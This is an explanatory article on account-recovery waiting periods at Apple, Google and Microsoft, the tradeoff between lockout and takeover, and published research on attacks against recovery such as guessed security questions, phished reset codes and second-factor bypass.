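# Account recovery waiting periods: the tradeoff between lockout and takeover, and its lessons for hijacked AI agents

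## What account recovery is and the two ways it can fail

Account recovery is how someone who can no longer sign in to an online account regains access. The person makes a recovery claim, a request for access without the normal means of signing in, and the provider (Apple, Google, a bank, a shop) has to decide whether the claimant owns the account. Some providers impose a waiting period of hours, days or weeks before the handover, when the claimant gets exclusive control, and meanwhile notify the addresses and devices already linked to the account. This gives an owner who still has access time to stop a false claim, but an owner who has lost all access can only wait. A version of the same problem arises when an outsider seizes an AI agent, an AI model that acts through software tools on someone's behalf, and its owner asks for it back.

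### Why recovery is harder than sign-in

The US standards institute, NIST, sets out rules for sign-in and recovery in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It defines recovery as the process users go through after losing control of the "authenticators" they need to sign in. The most common authenticator is still the password, a secret shared with the provider. Many accounts add a second factor, such as a code sent by text message, a code from an app, or a small hardware key. A trusted device is a phone or computer already signed in to the account, which the provider accepts as evidence that the user owns the account.

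When these are gone, the provider uses recovery factors, which are evidence it accepts in place of the normal sign-in. *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* examined 239 heavily visited websites and sorted their recovery factors into six types: access to a registered mailbox, access to a registered phone, answers to security questions, private information such as a card number, knowledge of past activity on the account, and codes issued earlier or generated by an app.

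Al Maqbali and Mitchell (2018) point out in *Web password recovery* that an office employee who forgets a password can go to the system administrator, who checks their identity and issues a new one. A web provider has usually never met its users. It can check that a claimant controls a phone number, but it cannot tell who is holding the phone. Rao and Sonkeri (2025) say in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that a provider cannot verify whether a claim is genuine.

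The fallback evidence also tends to be weaker than what it replaces. Strangers can guess the answers to security questions or find them on social media, and phone companies reassign old numbers. *SoK*, a survey of sign-in methods by Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), lists sign-in and recovery together as ways into an account, because an attacker can use either. *The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, explains how recovery can defeat a second factor. If an account requires a password and a text-message code, but the code is also enough to reset the password, then the code alone opens the account and the second factor adds nothing. Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 33 major sites that offer second factors and found that 12 could be opened this way with a single factor other than the password.

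Providers try to make up the shortfall with circumstantial evidence. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, set up test accounts at Google and tried to recover them from familiar and unfamiliar browsers and network addresses. In one set-up, the claimant could receive codes on the registered phone but could not open the account's own mailbox. Google let this claimant reset the password after 48 hours, notifying the owner in the meantime, but only from a familiar browser. The results also varied from day to day with the same set-up, so Google was evidently weighing other signals too.

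Such a decision cannot unlock any part of the account that is end-to-end encrypted. The user's devices encrypt the data before sending it, and the provider never holds usable keys, so it cannot read the files it stores. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues point out in *SoK*, the 2025 version of the survey, that the provider therefore cannot restore the data for a user who has lost the keys. It may still let the claimant into the account, but the photographs inside may be permanently unreadable. Apple gave this risk as its reason for making full encryption of cloud backups optional. Most encrypted services ask the user to store a recovery key, a long secret that can restore access to the data.

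### Takeover and lockout

A provider can get a recovery claim wrong in two ways. It can give the account to someone who is not its owner (takeover), or it can keep the real owner out, temporarily or permanently (lockout). Some services accept permanent lockout by design. IDPro, a professional body for people who build identity systems, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account with no appeal. IDPro does not call this a mistake. Whether it is one depends on the threats the service faces.

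Fingerprint and face readers make the same two kinds of error, and engineers measure both. NIST requires that a reader accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and recommends that it reject the right person less than 5 percent of the time. The limit on false rejections is deliberately looser because a rejected user can usually try again or sign in another way. Someone trying to recover an account has often run out of other ways to sign in, so false rejections at the same rate would do much more harm.

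An invented example shows how reducing one error can increase the other. A provider receives 1,000 recovery claims, 950 from owners and 50 from impostors, and can choose among three checks.

| What the claimant must show | Lockouts (of 950 owners) | Takeovers (of 50 impostors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code sent to the phone number on file | 19 | 30 |
| Code, plus a browser used before | 95 | 10 |
| Code, browser, plus an old password | 285 | 2 |

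Each extra requirement prevents some takeovers but locks out more owners, and the number of owners locked out per takeover prevented rises. Requiring a familiar browser prevents 20 takeovers and locks out 76 more owners, about four for each takeover prevented. Also requiring the old password prevents 8 more takeovers and locks out another 190 owners, about 24 for each. That tradeoff might be right for a bank but unreasonable for a games forum.

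The numbers of lockouts and takeovers depend on the mix of claimants as well as on the check. Under the strictest check, the provider turns away 333 people, and 285 of them are owners, because most claimants are owners. If attackers made half of the 1,000 claims, the middle check would produce 100 takeovers and 50 lockouts, even though it would still distinguish owners from attackers equally well.

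A waiting period lets a provider gather more evidence without asking the claimant for any. Suppose the provider adds a week's wait to the loosest check, and owners notice and stop 20 of the 30 false claims that would have succeeded. Takeovers drop to 10, as few as under the middle check, while the number of owners permanently locked out stays at 19, which is lower than under the middle check. But the 931 owners who would have got in at once now have to wait a week.

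Real account settings show the same tension. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, surveyed 185 people about their Google or Apple accounts and scored each account for security and lockout risk. None of the 94 Google accounts reached the top security score. That score required using a hardware key as the second factor and switching off every recovery method, so an owner who lost the key could not get back in. Their scale is harsh, since they gave every recovery mailbox the lowest mark without knowing how well its owner protected it.

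### Why the mailbox matters most

Someone who loses a mailbox can lose other accounts too, because other providers send their password resets there. Li and colleagues found that access to the registered mailbox was enough by itself to reset the password at 89.1 percent of the sites they studied. Wang and colleagues tested a different, smaller set of sites in late 2024 and got a similar result, with the mailbox alone opening accounts at 44 of the 49 sites that allow sign-in with a single factor. The samples are too different to compare closely, but there is no sign that websites have moved away from email.

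An owner who still has access to the mailbox can get back into nearly all of those accounts without remembering a password, and so can an intruder who gets into the mailbox. Second factors help, since with them switched on, the mailbox alone was enough at only 6 of 33 sites.

A mail provider cannot send a reset message to the mailbox the user is unable to open, as Al Maqbali and Mitchell point out, so it has to ask in advance for another address or a phone number. In Büttner and Gruschka's survey, 76 of the 94 Google users had given a second email address. That mailbox has its own password and its own recovery process. If two mailboxes each serve as the recovery address for the other, an intruder who enters one can take both, and an owner who loses access to both cannot use either to recover the other. If Google or Apple mistakenly hands a mailbox to an intruder, the intruder can therefore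 reach accounts at other companies too, which is a reason for Google and Apple to take longer over recovery than a shop would.

### Waiting periods and other delays

A waiting period differs from other delays because it exists to give somebody else time to object. The owner can stop the pending claim by pressing a button to deny it, signing in successfully, or being active on a trusted device. If no objection comes, the claim succeeds. NIST accepts "extended waiting times" as a normal feature of recovery because people rarely need to recover an account, and it requires the provider to notify the account holder of every recovery. If no notice reaches the owner, the wait does little except keep people out.

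Limits on repeated guesses work differently because they slow down a guesser whether or not the owner is paying attention. NIST tells providers to disable a password or other authenticator after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. A hundred tries at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST chose the limit to balance that chance against the trouble of sending an owner who makes mistakes into recovery. Fingerprint and face checks also pause for at least 30 seconds between tries after the first several failures.

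A third kind of delay applies to people who are already signed in. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a feature that guards against a thief who has the phone and knows its passcode. To change the account password away from the phone's familiar locations, the user must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass the check again.

Manual review is slow because people do it. Rao and Sonkeri distinguish automated recovery from what they call remediation, in which staff help the victim of a hijacking and check the victim's real-life identity. How long this takes depends on the queue and the documents. A review ends when someone makes a decision, whereas a waiting period expires on its own and the claimant then gets in by default. One can follow the other, and an owner told only to expect an answer in several days may not know which is under way.

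### Four claimants

How much good a waiting period does depends on who is asking, and the provider may not know that when the claim arrives.

The forgetful owner has lost only a password. The laptop is still signed in and the phone number still works. Under NIST's definition, this person is not in recovery if another authenticator still works, although they may click the same link as someone who is. Such claims are common. Rao and Sonkeri report that four out of five users had forgotten at least one credential in the previous 90 days. The provider already has good evidence of who the person is, so a wait adds little. If the owner remembers the password partway through the wait and signs in, that cancels the claim and does no harm.

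An owner who has lost their phone is much worse off, since the phone may have been the second factor, the trusted device and the place where recovery codes arrive. Büttner and Gruschka found that losing the main phone could shut out 10 of their 94 Google users and 16 of their 91 Apple users. Their model left out Apple's customer service and recovery contacts (people named in advance who can help), so some of the 16 probably had another way back. When an authenticator is lost, NIST advises providers to assume that someone else has it. A thief who keeps using the phone during the waiting period may look like an active owner, and the real owner's claim may fail as a result. If nobody uses the phone, the owner still has to wait the full period.

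When an intruder already controls an account, the waiting period can protect the intruder instead of the owner. The intruder has changed the password and perhaps the recovery number, and the recent activity is the intruder's too, so by the provider's usual signs the intruder looks like the owner. Notices of the real owner's recovery claim may go to the intruder. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the victim's phone or mailbox can delete such alerts before the victim sees them. The intruder can also object to the claim. The owner may need a human reviewer or a record of the account from before the hijacking.

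The waiting period exists to stop impostors, who may control the owner's mailbox or phone number, or may only know a good deal about the owner. It works if the owner sees the notice and reacts in time. Some impostors want only to deny the owner access. Al Maqbali and Mitchell note that an impostor who manages only to change the password has still denied the owner the service. Rao and Sonkeri describe an attacker with no recovery factor who triggers recovery repeatedly until the provider suspects an attack and blocks the account.

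## How Apple's and Google's waiting periods work

Apple and Google both use a waiting period as a last resort, when claimants have no quicker way to prove that an account is theirs. They differ in how much they publish about its length and in what can stop a claim.

### Apple's account recovery

According to Apple's current help page, *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*, someone still signed in on an iPhone or other trusted device can change a forgotten password there without waiting. A user without a trusted device has to provide recovery factors, which may include a code sent to the trusted phone number, access to the account's email address, the security code of the payment card on file, or a code from a recovery contact. Apple also accepts a passcode the user has used before, along with a code sent by text message.

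The card check can fail even when the owner types everything correctly. If the card issuer declines the verification, Apple tells the claimant that the details are wrong and advises them to go back and choose the option for people who don't have the card.

Apple's route with a waiting period, called account recovery, is for people who cannot pass these checks. Apple's example is someone who traded in an old iPhone, has no other trusted device, and has already moved to a new phone number. The claimant starts at iforgot.apple.com in Safari, or in Apple's Support app on a borrowed device or one in an Apple shop. Where possible, the website redirects the claimant to a trusted device, which makes the wait unnecessary. Apple turns account recovery off for users who have set up a recovery key.

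According to the 2024 version of Apple's *How to use account recovery*, Apple emails the claimant within 72 hours to confirm the request and give the date and time when access should return. The claimant can also check the remaining time at iforgot.apple.com. When the wait is over, Apple sends a text message or makes an automated call with instructions for regaining access. A later version, quoted in a reply to Shannen012 (2025) in *Will Apple call or text my number for account recovery?*, adds that a claimant who gets neither the text nor the call can go to apple.com/recover once the date has passed.

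Apple says the length of the wait depends on what information the claimant can provide, and that contacting the company cannot shorten it. Apple sometimes offers to send a six-digit code to the account's primary email address, and a claimant who enters it may regain access sooner or immediately. Card details can also shorten the wait once the card issuer has confirmed them. Apple advises anyone who expects to have a trusted device or phone number back within a few days to wait for that instead, because it will be faster.

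Several things cancel a pending claim:

- The claimant remembers the password and signs in.
- The claimant finds a device that is still signed in and uses it to change the password.
- Apple detects activity from a signed-in device, whoever is using it.
- Someone who did not make the claim follows the cancellation instructions in the confirmation email.

Because of the activity rule, Apple tells people who started recovery on the web to turn off all their Apple devices until the wait ends. People who started on a device running iOS 17, macOS 27, or later can keep using that device.

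Apple's published estimate of the wait is "several days or more". The only more specific figures come from users on its support forum. In *How long is the wait time for Apple Account recovery?* (leeeeeeeeeeeeee, 2025), a user replies to the poster that Apple evaluates the claim for 24 to 72 hours, and then the website shows a final waiting time, which can run to weeks. This fits a January 2026 case, *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received* (dqnl210, 2026), in which the countdown went from about 24 hours to 6 days. Someone who had been through the process replied that other accounts show 3 days or 27. In *Lost account access* (2026), a developer reports a ten-day wait that ended in April without the promised call or message. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so these reports show that long waits happen but not how common they are.

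The original question in the 2025 thread was why Apple sends the estimated waiting time to the email address the claimant is trying to recover. The message is useless to the claimant, but it makes more sense as a warning to anyone who can still open the mailbox.

### Google's security hold

Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* says that its waiting period, called a security hold, lasts from 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky Google judges the claim to be. The 48-hour delay that Büttner and colleagues met in their tests is near the short end. Google does not publish the factors it uses to judge risk. Its *Why your account recovery request is delayed* says only that a hold helps to protect the account when something about the claim is unusual.

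During the hold, Google sends notices to the recovery phone number and email address and to other contact details it has for the owner. An owner who gets one can deny the claim. Google also cancels the claim as a possible hijacking if someone signs in to the account during the hold. Apple cancels a claim if there is activity on a device that was already signed in, but Google does not list this as a reason for cancelling.

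Even if nobody objects, Google sends a password reset link only if it determines at the end of the hold that the claimant is the owner. The link works for 7 days, so an owner who has waited a month and then misses the email may have to start again.

Google suggests that claimants try again if they get better evidence during the hold, such as access to a device they normally use, because this may get them in faster. It doesn't limit the number of attempts.

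Google may impose longer holds on accounts with two-step verification, its name for a second factor. It says only that extra layers of protection can take longer. A likely reason is that someone without the password or the second factor has less of the evidence an owner would normally have. As a result, an owner who followed the usual security advice may wait longer than one who didn't.

An intruder's obvious move is to replace the owner's recovery phone number, so for 7 days after contact details change, Google "may still offer" to send codes to the previous number or address. Google doesn't guarantee this, although people sometimes say it does. The new details may take up to 7 days to take effect.

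### Microsoft's thirty days

Microsoft imposes a wait when a user changes an account's contact details, which it calls security info. If a user removes a way of verifying sign-ins, that method keeps working for 30 days, and anyone who can sign in to the account's security page can cancel the removal. Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* warns users that someone else may have access to their account if they see a removal they did not request.

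Replacing all the details at once has bigger consequences, according to Microsoft's *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?* Microsoft restricts the account for 30 days and sends notices to the old phone number or email address. The signed-in user can still read mail, open most stored files and buy things from Microsoft's shop, but cannot change the password, the payment cards or the account's other names. If two-factor verification was on, the user cannot read mail or open files either. Microsoft will not shorten the 30 days. The person who made the change can cancel it, but only with access to the old details.

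On an account without two-factor verification, an intruder who knows the password can still read the owner's mail for the whole month. This restriction only stops the intruder from changing the password to lock the owner out.

| | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What leads to a wait | A claimant cannot supply enough recovery factors | A claim looks unusual or risky | Someone replaces all the contact details |
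| Length | "Several days or more" | 6 hours to 30 days | 30 days |
| Where notices go | The account's email address | Recovery phone, recovery email and other contact details | The old phone number or email address |
| What stops it | Sign-in, activity on a signed-in device, or the instructions in the email | Denial or a successful sign-in | Cancellation with the old details, or a report that someone else made the change |
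| What happens at the end | Text or call with instructions for getting in | Google decides, then sends a link valid for 7 days | The new details take effect |

Smaller services use similar rules. Authy, Twilio's app for generating sign-in codes, lets an account holder cancel a recovery claim through a link in an email. Twilio's *2FA Account Recovery Cancelled* says the company also cancels a claim automatically when the account holder tries to use the account during recovery.

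### Why silence counts as evidence

All of these rules depend on an inference from silence. If the claimant were an impostor, the real owner would notice the claim, be able to object, and do so in time. So if nobody objects, the claimant is probably the owner.

The invented example from the previous section shows how much silence can be worth. Under the loosest check, 931 owners and 30 impostors had enough evidence to get in, or about 31 owners for every impostor. If real owners stop two thirds of the false claims, 10 impostors remain and the ratio rises to about 93 to 1. If they stop only a fifth, 24 impostors remain and the ratio is about 39 to 1, which is hardly better than before the wait. Put generally, and assuming nobody cancels a genuine claim by accident, silence multiplies the odds that the claimant is the owner by

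1 / (1 − s)

where s is the share of false claims that real owners stop. To stop a claim, an owner has to notice it, be able to object, and be quick enough, so s is the product of three probabilities. If each is 80 percent, real owners stop only about half of the false claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If any one of them is zero, silence tells the provider nothing.

Account recovery has long used inactivity as evidence. Blessing and colleagues note that in 2008 Gmail let people recover an account with security questions only if nobody had used it for the past five days. Because the rule was based on inactivity before the claim, it worked even if the owner never read a notice. But an owner who checked mail on Monday and forgot the password on Tuesday could not use the questions until the weekend.

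Blessing and colleagues describe a design by Orsini and others that goes much further. Anyone who knows the account's email address can ask for access, with no other evidence. The design assumes that an owner who still has access will reject a false request within the time allowed, so if nobody rejects the request, the owner must have lost access and made it. This only works if the owner is the first to know about the loss, and a thief who has just taken the owner's only device knows sooner. Blessing and colleagues doubt that any such scheme could work for the general public. Apple and Google ask for more evidence, so they rely less on the owner's silence, but what that silence adds to their decisions depends on the same assumption that the owner knows first.

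### Whether owners notice and can object

Blessing and colleagues consider a delay with notice essential when a recovery contact can help someone get into an account, since the contact could pretend to be the owner. But they note that the delay protects only people who check their accounts regularly, and they cite research that found users often fail to recognise or respond to notices of malicious sign-ins.

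Many services give their users little to notice. For a study published in 2026, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, created accounts at 100 popular services and then signed in from a second device posing as an intruder's. It had a foreign network address, altered browser details and a clock three hours slow. They compared what each service showed the account's owner afterwards:

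- At 29 services, the owner got no notices and had no log of account activity to check.
- Another 34 had some kind of log but sent no notices, so the owner would have had to go looking.
- The remaining 37 sent notices of some kind.

Apple was among the services that sent notices, both by email and to the user's device. Some services' notices were inaccurate. Shopify, for example, sent five new-device emails when the researchers had used only two devices. Descriptions of the device or location behind a sign-in were also often easy to fake. Bhattacharya and colleagues disguised the source at 41 of the 61 services that gave such a description.

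Owners who receive a notice may also fail to act on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about 80 percent of people who received a notice of a suspicious sign-in took no protective step, such as changing their password. If owners responded to recovery notices at the same rate, they would stop only about a fifth of the false claims, as in one case of the example. I think the rate might be higher, because a message saying that a stranger will get the account next Thursday, with a button to refuse, is more alarming and easier to act on than a sign-in notice. The 100-service study also tested sign-ins, and by its own account its procedure may not have triggered every notice. Both results are reasons to doubt that nearly all owners would respond to a recovery notice, but neither measures how many would.

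An owner who does notice may still be unable to object. In *How to cancel an unauthorized ‘security info replacement’?* (TwicedConcernedUser, 2024), a user describes an email from Microsoft on 30 May saying that someone had started to replace all the account's security info with an unfamiliar address. A reminder on 13 June said the change would happen on 29 June. The user could still sign in and had already changed the password, but found no pending change on the security page and no button to cancel one. A support agent could find no request either and concluded that the emails were a scam, but a Microsoft specialist on the forum checked the sender and said they were genuine. The thread ends before 29 June, so it does not show whether the account was in real danger. It does show that an attentive owner with two weeks left could not tell whether an objection had gone through, so the provider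 would be wrong to treat that owner's silence as consent.

### The traveller, the dead owner and the forgotten tablet

An owner who spends two weeks hiking without a phone signal would not see a false claim, or be able to deny it, until they returned. A three-day hold would run out long before then, but a 30-day hold would leave time to object.

Travel also makes a genuine claim harder. An owner who loses a phone abroad will probably make the claim from an unfamiliar device and network, which Google may treat as unusual and respond to with a longer hold. At Apple, activity on a laptop left on and signed in at home can cancel the claim, and the owner cannot turn it off from another country. Apple's advice to wait for a trusted device suits an owner who will be home soon, but does not help one who needs the account to find a boarding pass.

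No waiting period can protect the account of an owner who has died, because the provider can't distinguish a dead owner's silence from that of someone who has lost every device and forgotten the password. Blessing and colleagues point out that access after a death is therefore fairly simple for someone the owner had named as a recovery contact at Apple, who is probably close enough to the owner to answer any further questions. That person may also be in the house with the owner's devices and can switch them off, as Apple instructs genuine claimants to do. The motive may be innocent, as in their example of a relative who wants the family photographs and then finds years of private messages. Apple has a separate procedure for deaths, in which a person the owner chose in advance presents a death certificate, but a relative who uses ordinary recovery never has to mention the death.

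A forgotten tablet can cause the opposite error, in which the real owner's claim is cancelled even though nobody else wants the account. If an old iPad in a drawer or a child's bedroom is still signed in, Apple takes its activity as a sign that the owner has access and cancels the claim. Often that is right, since the owner can use the iPad to change the password at once. But if nobody remembers the iPad's passcode, the owner can't use it to change the password, and its activity can still cancel the claim. Apple advises turning such a device off, but an owner who has forgotten that the iPad exists may not work out why the claim failed. In *Recovery Account Request being canceling*, a thread on Apple's forum, a user warns that using a device too early can restart the whole process.

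An accidental cancellation does not let an impostor in, but it prolongs the owner's lockout. A provider could reduce the problem by telling the claimant which type of device cancelled the claim, though this would also tell an impostor which device to watch out for. Under Google's published rules, only a denial or a new sign-in cancels a claim, which avoids the problem. However, this means that an owner who ignores the notices on a signed-in phone does not stop a false claim just by using the phone.

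### When an intruder already holds the account

The argument from silence also assumes that whoever objects is the owner, which is often false after a hijacking.

Suppose an intruder has changed the password on an Apple account and signed in on their own phone. The owner, who has lost the trusted devices and phone number, starts account recovery. Apple emails the confirmation to the account's address, which the intruder may be reading. Even if the intruder misses the email, their ordinary use of the phone cancels the claim, because Apple's rule counts it as activity from a signed-in device. The owner can't prevent this by turning off their own devices. At Google, the intruder can cancel the owner's claim by signing in with the new password, or deny it if the notices now go to the intruder's phone number. Either company may look at other signs before letting an intruder stop a claim, but neither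 company's published rules describe an exception for this case.

A different set of delays protects the owner by slowing down the intruder's changes. Apple may make a newly added device wait a short time before it can change critical account details, and the owner can use an older trusted device to change them in the meantime. Under Google's 2024 instructions, sensitive actions such as changing the password or downloading all the data required a device or security key that had been linked to the account for at least 7 days. A person without one might have to wait 7 days, after which Google allowed the action without the check. After an unusual sign-in, Google may also block changes to the recovery phone or email until the following week. Once one of these is changed, Google may still send codes to the old phone or email for 7 more days.

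If both delays apply in full, an owner could have about two weeks from the intruder's first sign-in to take the account back with the original phone number. After that, the rules for recovery claims favour the intruder. The owner's chances therefore depend heavily on finding out early, and an intruder can delay that by deleting notices from the owner's mailbox or locking the owner out of the account. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that a locked-out owner can no longer see the account's logs. Even an owner who can open the logs may see nothing strange if the intruder has made their device look like one of the owner's.

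These delays favour whoever has been linked to the account longest. That is usually the owner, but the delays also work against an owner who has a good reason for making a change. Suppose a thief steals a phone, and the owner replaces its number on the Google account the same afternoon. For the next 7 days, Google may still offer to send codes to the stolen phone.

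## What research has found about attacks on automated recovery

Apple and Google use waiting periods as a last resort, so an impostor may do better to obtain stronger evidence, such as a code from the owner's phone, than to wait. Most research on attacks has measured how hard such evidence is to obtain. Researchers have rarely tested waiting periods themselves, so they mostly have to infer how a wait would affect each attack.

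### Security questions

In 2009, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all relied on personal questions to reset mailbox passwords. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) had users answer these questions and then asked the users' acquaintances to guess the answers. The acquaintances succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. Six months later, 20 percent of the users had forgotten their own answers.

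*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed hundreds of millions of Google users' answers to security questions, along with millions of recovery claims. With a single guess, an attacker would have had a 19.7 percent chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food (pizza). With ten guesses, the chance was 39 percent for a Korean-speaking user's city of birth and 21 percent for a Spanish-speaking user's father's middle name. In a survey, 37 percent of users said they had given false answers, often hoping to make them harder to guess. This had the opposite effect because people tended to choose the same false answers.

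Forgetting was just as big a problem. Forty percent of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their answers when they needed them, whereas more than 80 percent managed to use a code sent by text message. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, recall of the favourite food fell from 74 percent after a month to 47 percent after a year, partly because tastes change. The answers to the questions that looked safest were the hardest to remember, and only 9 percent of users could give their frequent flyer number.

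Asking two questions instead of one makes guessing harder but locks out more owners. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, estimated the effect from Google's data, although Google never asked more than one question. With city of birth alone, 79 percent of owners got in, as did 6.9 percent of attackers given ten guesses. Adding the father's middle name would cut those figures to 59 percent and 1 percent. For the 950 owners and 50 impostors in the earlier invented example, the second question would prevent about 3 takeovers and lock out 190 more owners, or more than 60 owners for each takeover prevented.

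The 1 percent figure is also too low for some attackers. It comes from multiplying the chances of guessing each answer, which is reasonable for a stranger, but a cousin who knows one answer probably knows the other. Strangers can look up both answers for a public figure. Bonneau and colleagues recount that in 2008 an attacker got into the politician Sarah Palin's Yahoo mailbox by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband.

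In 2015, Google used security questions only as a last resort and never accepted an answer as the only proof of ownership. Al Maqbali and Mitchell still listed Apple and Google among the companies collecting such answers in January 2018. When Büttner and colleagues tested Google between October 2021 and March 2022, the only recovery factors in its account settings were an email address and a phone number.

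A waiting period would stop many attacks of this kind. A stranger who guesses the name of a pet does not control the owner's phone or mailbox, so the owner gets the notices and can deny the claim. A waiting period would be less effective against a relative or housemate, who may know when the owner is away or be able to pick up the owner's phone.

### Reset codes that owners hand over

Codes sent to a phone are easier for owners to use than security questions, but an impostor can trick the owner into passing one on. Gelernter, Kalma and colleagues studied one such trick in *The Password Reset MitM Attack* (2017). The impostor runs an ordinary-looking website that offers, say, a free download. The site asks the visitor for a phone number and promises to send a code. The impostor then asks Facebook to reset the password of the account with that number. Facebook texts the visitor a genuine reset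 code, and the visitor, who was expecting a code, types it into the impostor's site.

Gelernter and colleagues tried this on 88 student volunteers who believed they were signing up for a memory experiment. Of those who received Facebook's normal message, 90.5 percent gave up the code. The others received a longer message warning that someone had asked to reset their Facebook password and telling them not to share the code, and 79.5 percent still gave it up. Many had looked only for the digits, sometimes in the phone's notification without opening the message. Others noticed Facebook's name and assumed the experiment used Facebook for signing in.

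Automated phone calls were not much better. Google's English call named the company and warned against sharing the code, but did not mention a password reset. Only 18 percent of the 39 people who heard this version stopped the attack. The Spanish, Arabic, Dutch and Hebrew versions left out Google's name and the warning, and nobody who heard them stopped the attack.

The participants were all students at one institute, so the percentages may not hold for the public. The experimenters did not take over any participant's account, but they had checked on their own accounts that the code was enough to take one over.

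Changing the format of the message worked much better than strengthening its warning. When the text message contained a long link instead of a code, none of 46 participants passed it on. A long link is awkward to copy into another site, and people tend to tap it instead. In this design, tapping it opened a page warning them about the reset. A longer phone call that made listeners press keys to confirm they had asked for a reset also protected all 45 people who tried it. Snapchat and Yahoo fixed the weaknesses that Gelernter and colleagues reported to them. Google, LinkedIn and Yandex said they planned to, while Facebook had no immediate plans to change.

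Applying a waiting period to these attacks would probably stop many of them. The owner still has the phone and the mailbox, and a notice that arrived the next morning would be harder to mistake for part of a download. But a valid code is sometimes enough to skip the wait, as at Apple, so an impostor who tricks the owner into giving up the code can skip it too.

Delay can even help an impostor if reset codes take too long to expire. In 2016, Gelernter and colleagues found that reset codes stayed valid for between 15 minutes, at several companies, and 24 hours, at eBay. An impostor who obtained a long-lived code at noon could wait to use it until the owner was asleep.

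### When the mailbox defeats the second factor

Websites have long relied on email for password resets. Al Maqbali and Mitchell cite an early count in which 92 percent of 138 sites used it. Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023), in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, examined 158 sites popular across 30 countries and found that many still verified users only by sending an email. A second factor is supposed to keep out an intruder who has access to the user's email.

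For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues opened accounts at 71 sites in August and September 2022 and turned on a second factor at each. A week later they tried to regain access without it. They still had the password and access to the email account. Where a site had no automated recovery, they told its support team that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They did not use the backup codes that many sites had given them.

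The researchers regained 37 of the 71 accounts. Six of those used email as the second factor, and the researchers had never lost access to it. Excluding those six, recovery removed the second factor's protection at 31 of 65 sites, or 48 percent.

| What the site did | Sites | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for knowledge about the account | 10 | Access |
| Accepted email, which was the second factor | 6 | Access |
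| Let the claimant in with no further questions | 4 | Access |
| Switched the second factor off after a wait | 3 | Access |
| Demanded identity or payment documents | 13 | No access |
| Insisted on the second factor or agreed backup | 10 | No access |
| Offered no usable way to make contact | 6 | No access |

Most of the other successful cases took only a few emails from the registered address. In total, access to the mailbox was enough at 26 of the 37 sites, including the six that used email as the second factor. An intruder with access to the mailbox can usually reset the password too, so at those sites, breaking into the mailbox could be enough to take over the account.

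The information sites asked for was often weak evidence of ownership. It included the claimant's organisation, internet provider and usual location, and the date the account was created. Someone could look up much of this or find it in the mailbox. One site asked for the date of the account's last broadcast, which may well have been public. Two business services tried to protect team accounts by asking the account's owner to approve the reset. But the account had only one user, so the request went to the same mailbox as the claim, and Amft and colleagues approved it themselves.

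Recovery requirements depended partly on a site's business. Amft and colleagues also read the help pages of 1,303 sites that offer a second factor. Almost only cryptocurrency sites asked for an official identity document or a selfie with a handwritten note, while universities were more likely to send people to a local administrator. Across all sites, the most common instructions were to contact support (38 percent) or use a backup code (35 percent). But valuable accounts did not reliably get stronger protection. Amft and colleagues regained half the accounts on the tested sites that are useless without payment or other financial data.

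Some sites let the researchers in because the account was hardly used, so a mistake would do little harm, while others refused for the same reason, since the claimant could open a new one. Nine sites let the researchers in despite having explicitly warned that losing the second factor would mean losing the account.

*Adventures in Recovery Land* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 other services and found a similar result. The researchers set up a second factor with no additional backup, then tried to get in with only the password and the mailbox. They regained access at 52.6 percent of the services. The services had no common practice on evidence, which ranged from mailbox access and basic account details to personal information and identity documents. During setup, 28 of the services never mentioned that a user might lose the second factor.

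Wang and colleagues' tests in late 2024 suggest that account recovery still often lets people bypass the second factor. The three sets of sites differ too much to show whether the problem has become less common. Amft and colleagues also used new, free and nearly empty accounts, and some sites might protect a busy account better.

The three sites with waits switched off the second factor after 3 to 14 days, during which they sent several reminders and warnings to the registered mailbox. This could stop an impostor who has stolen only the password, because the owner would see the warnings. An impostor who controls the mailbox could delete the warnings, and the wait would then only slow the takeover. A wait can stop that impostor only if some notices go elsewhere, such as to a phone or a signed-in device.

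### Asking for more when a claim looks risky

Sites can ask for more proof only when a recovery claim looks suspicious. Büttner and colleagues tested for this at five companies known to do something similar at sign-in. For the four besides Google, they signed in to test accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks to establish a normal pattern. They then claimed to have forgotten the password, once from the usual browser and once through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. They did not use Tor in the Google tests described earlier.

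| Company and date | Familiar claimant | Suspicious claimant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2021–22 | Email check | Request for an old password, then email check |
| LinkedIn, 2023 | Emailed code | One to five puzzles, then emailed code |
| Amazon, 2023 | Emailed code, sometimes after a puzzle | The same, with a puzzle added for one older account |
| Dropbox, 2023 | Emailed link | The same |
| GOG, a games shop, 2023 | Puzzle, then emailed link | The same |

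These results are for accounts without a second factor, and the Google row shows one of several set-ups. The puzzles were CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from software. They make automated attacks on thousands of accounts more expensive, but an impostor targeting one account can solve them by hand. At Google, claimants could skip the request for an old password and continue.

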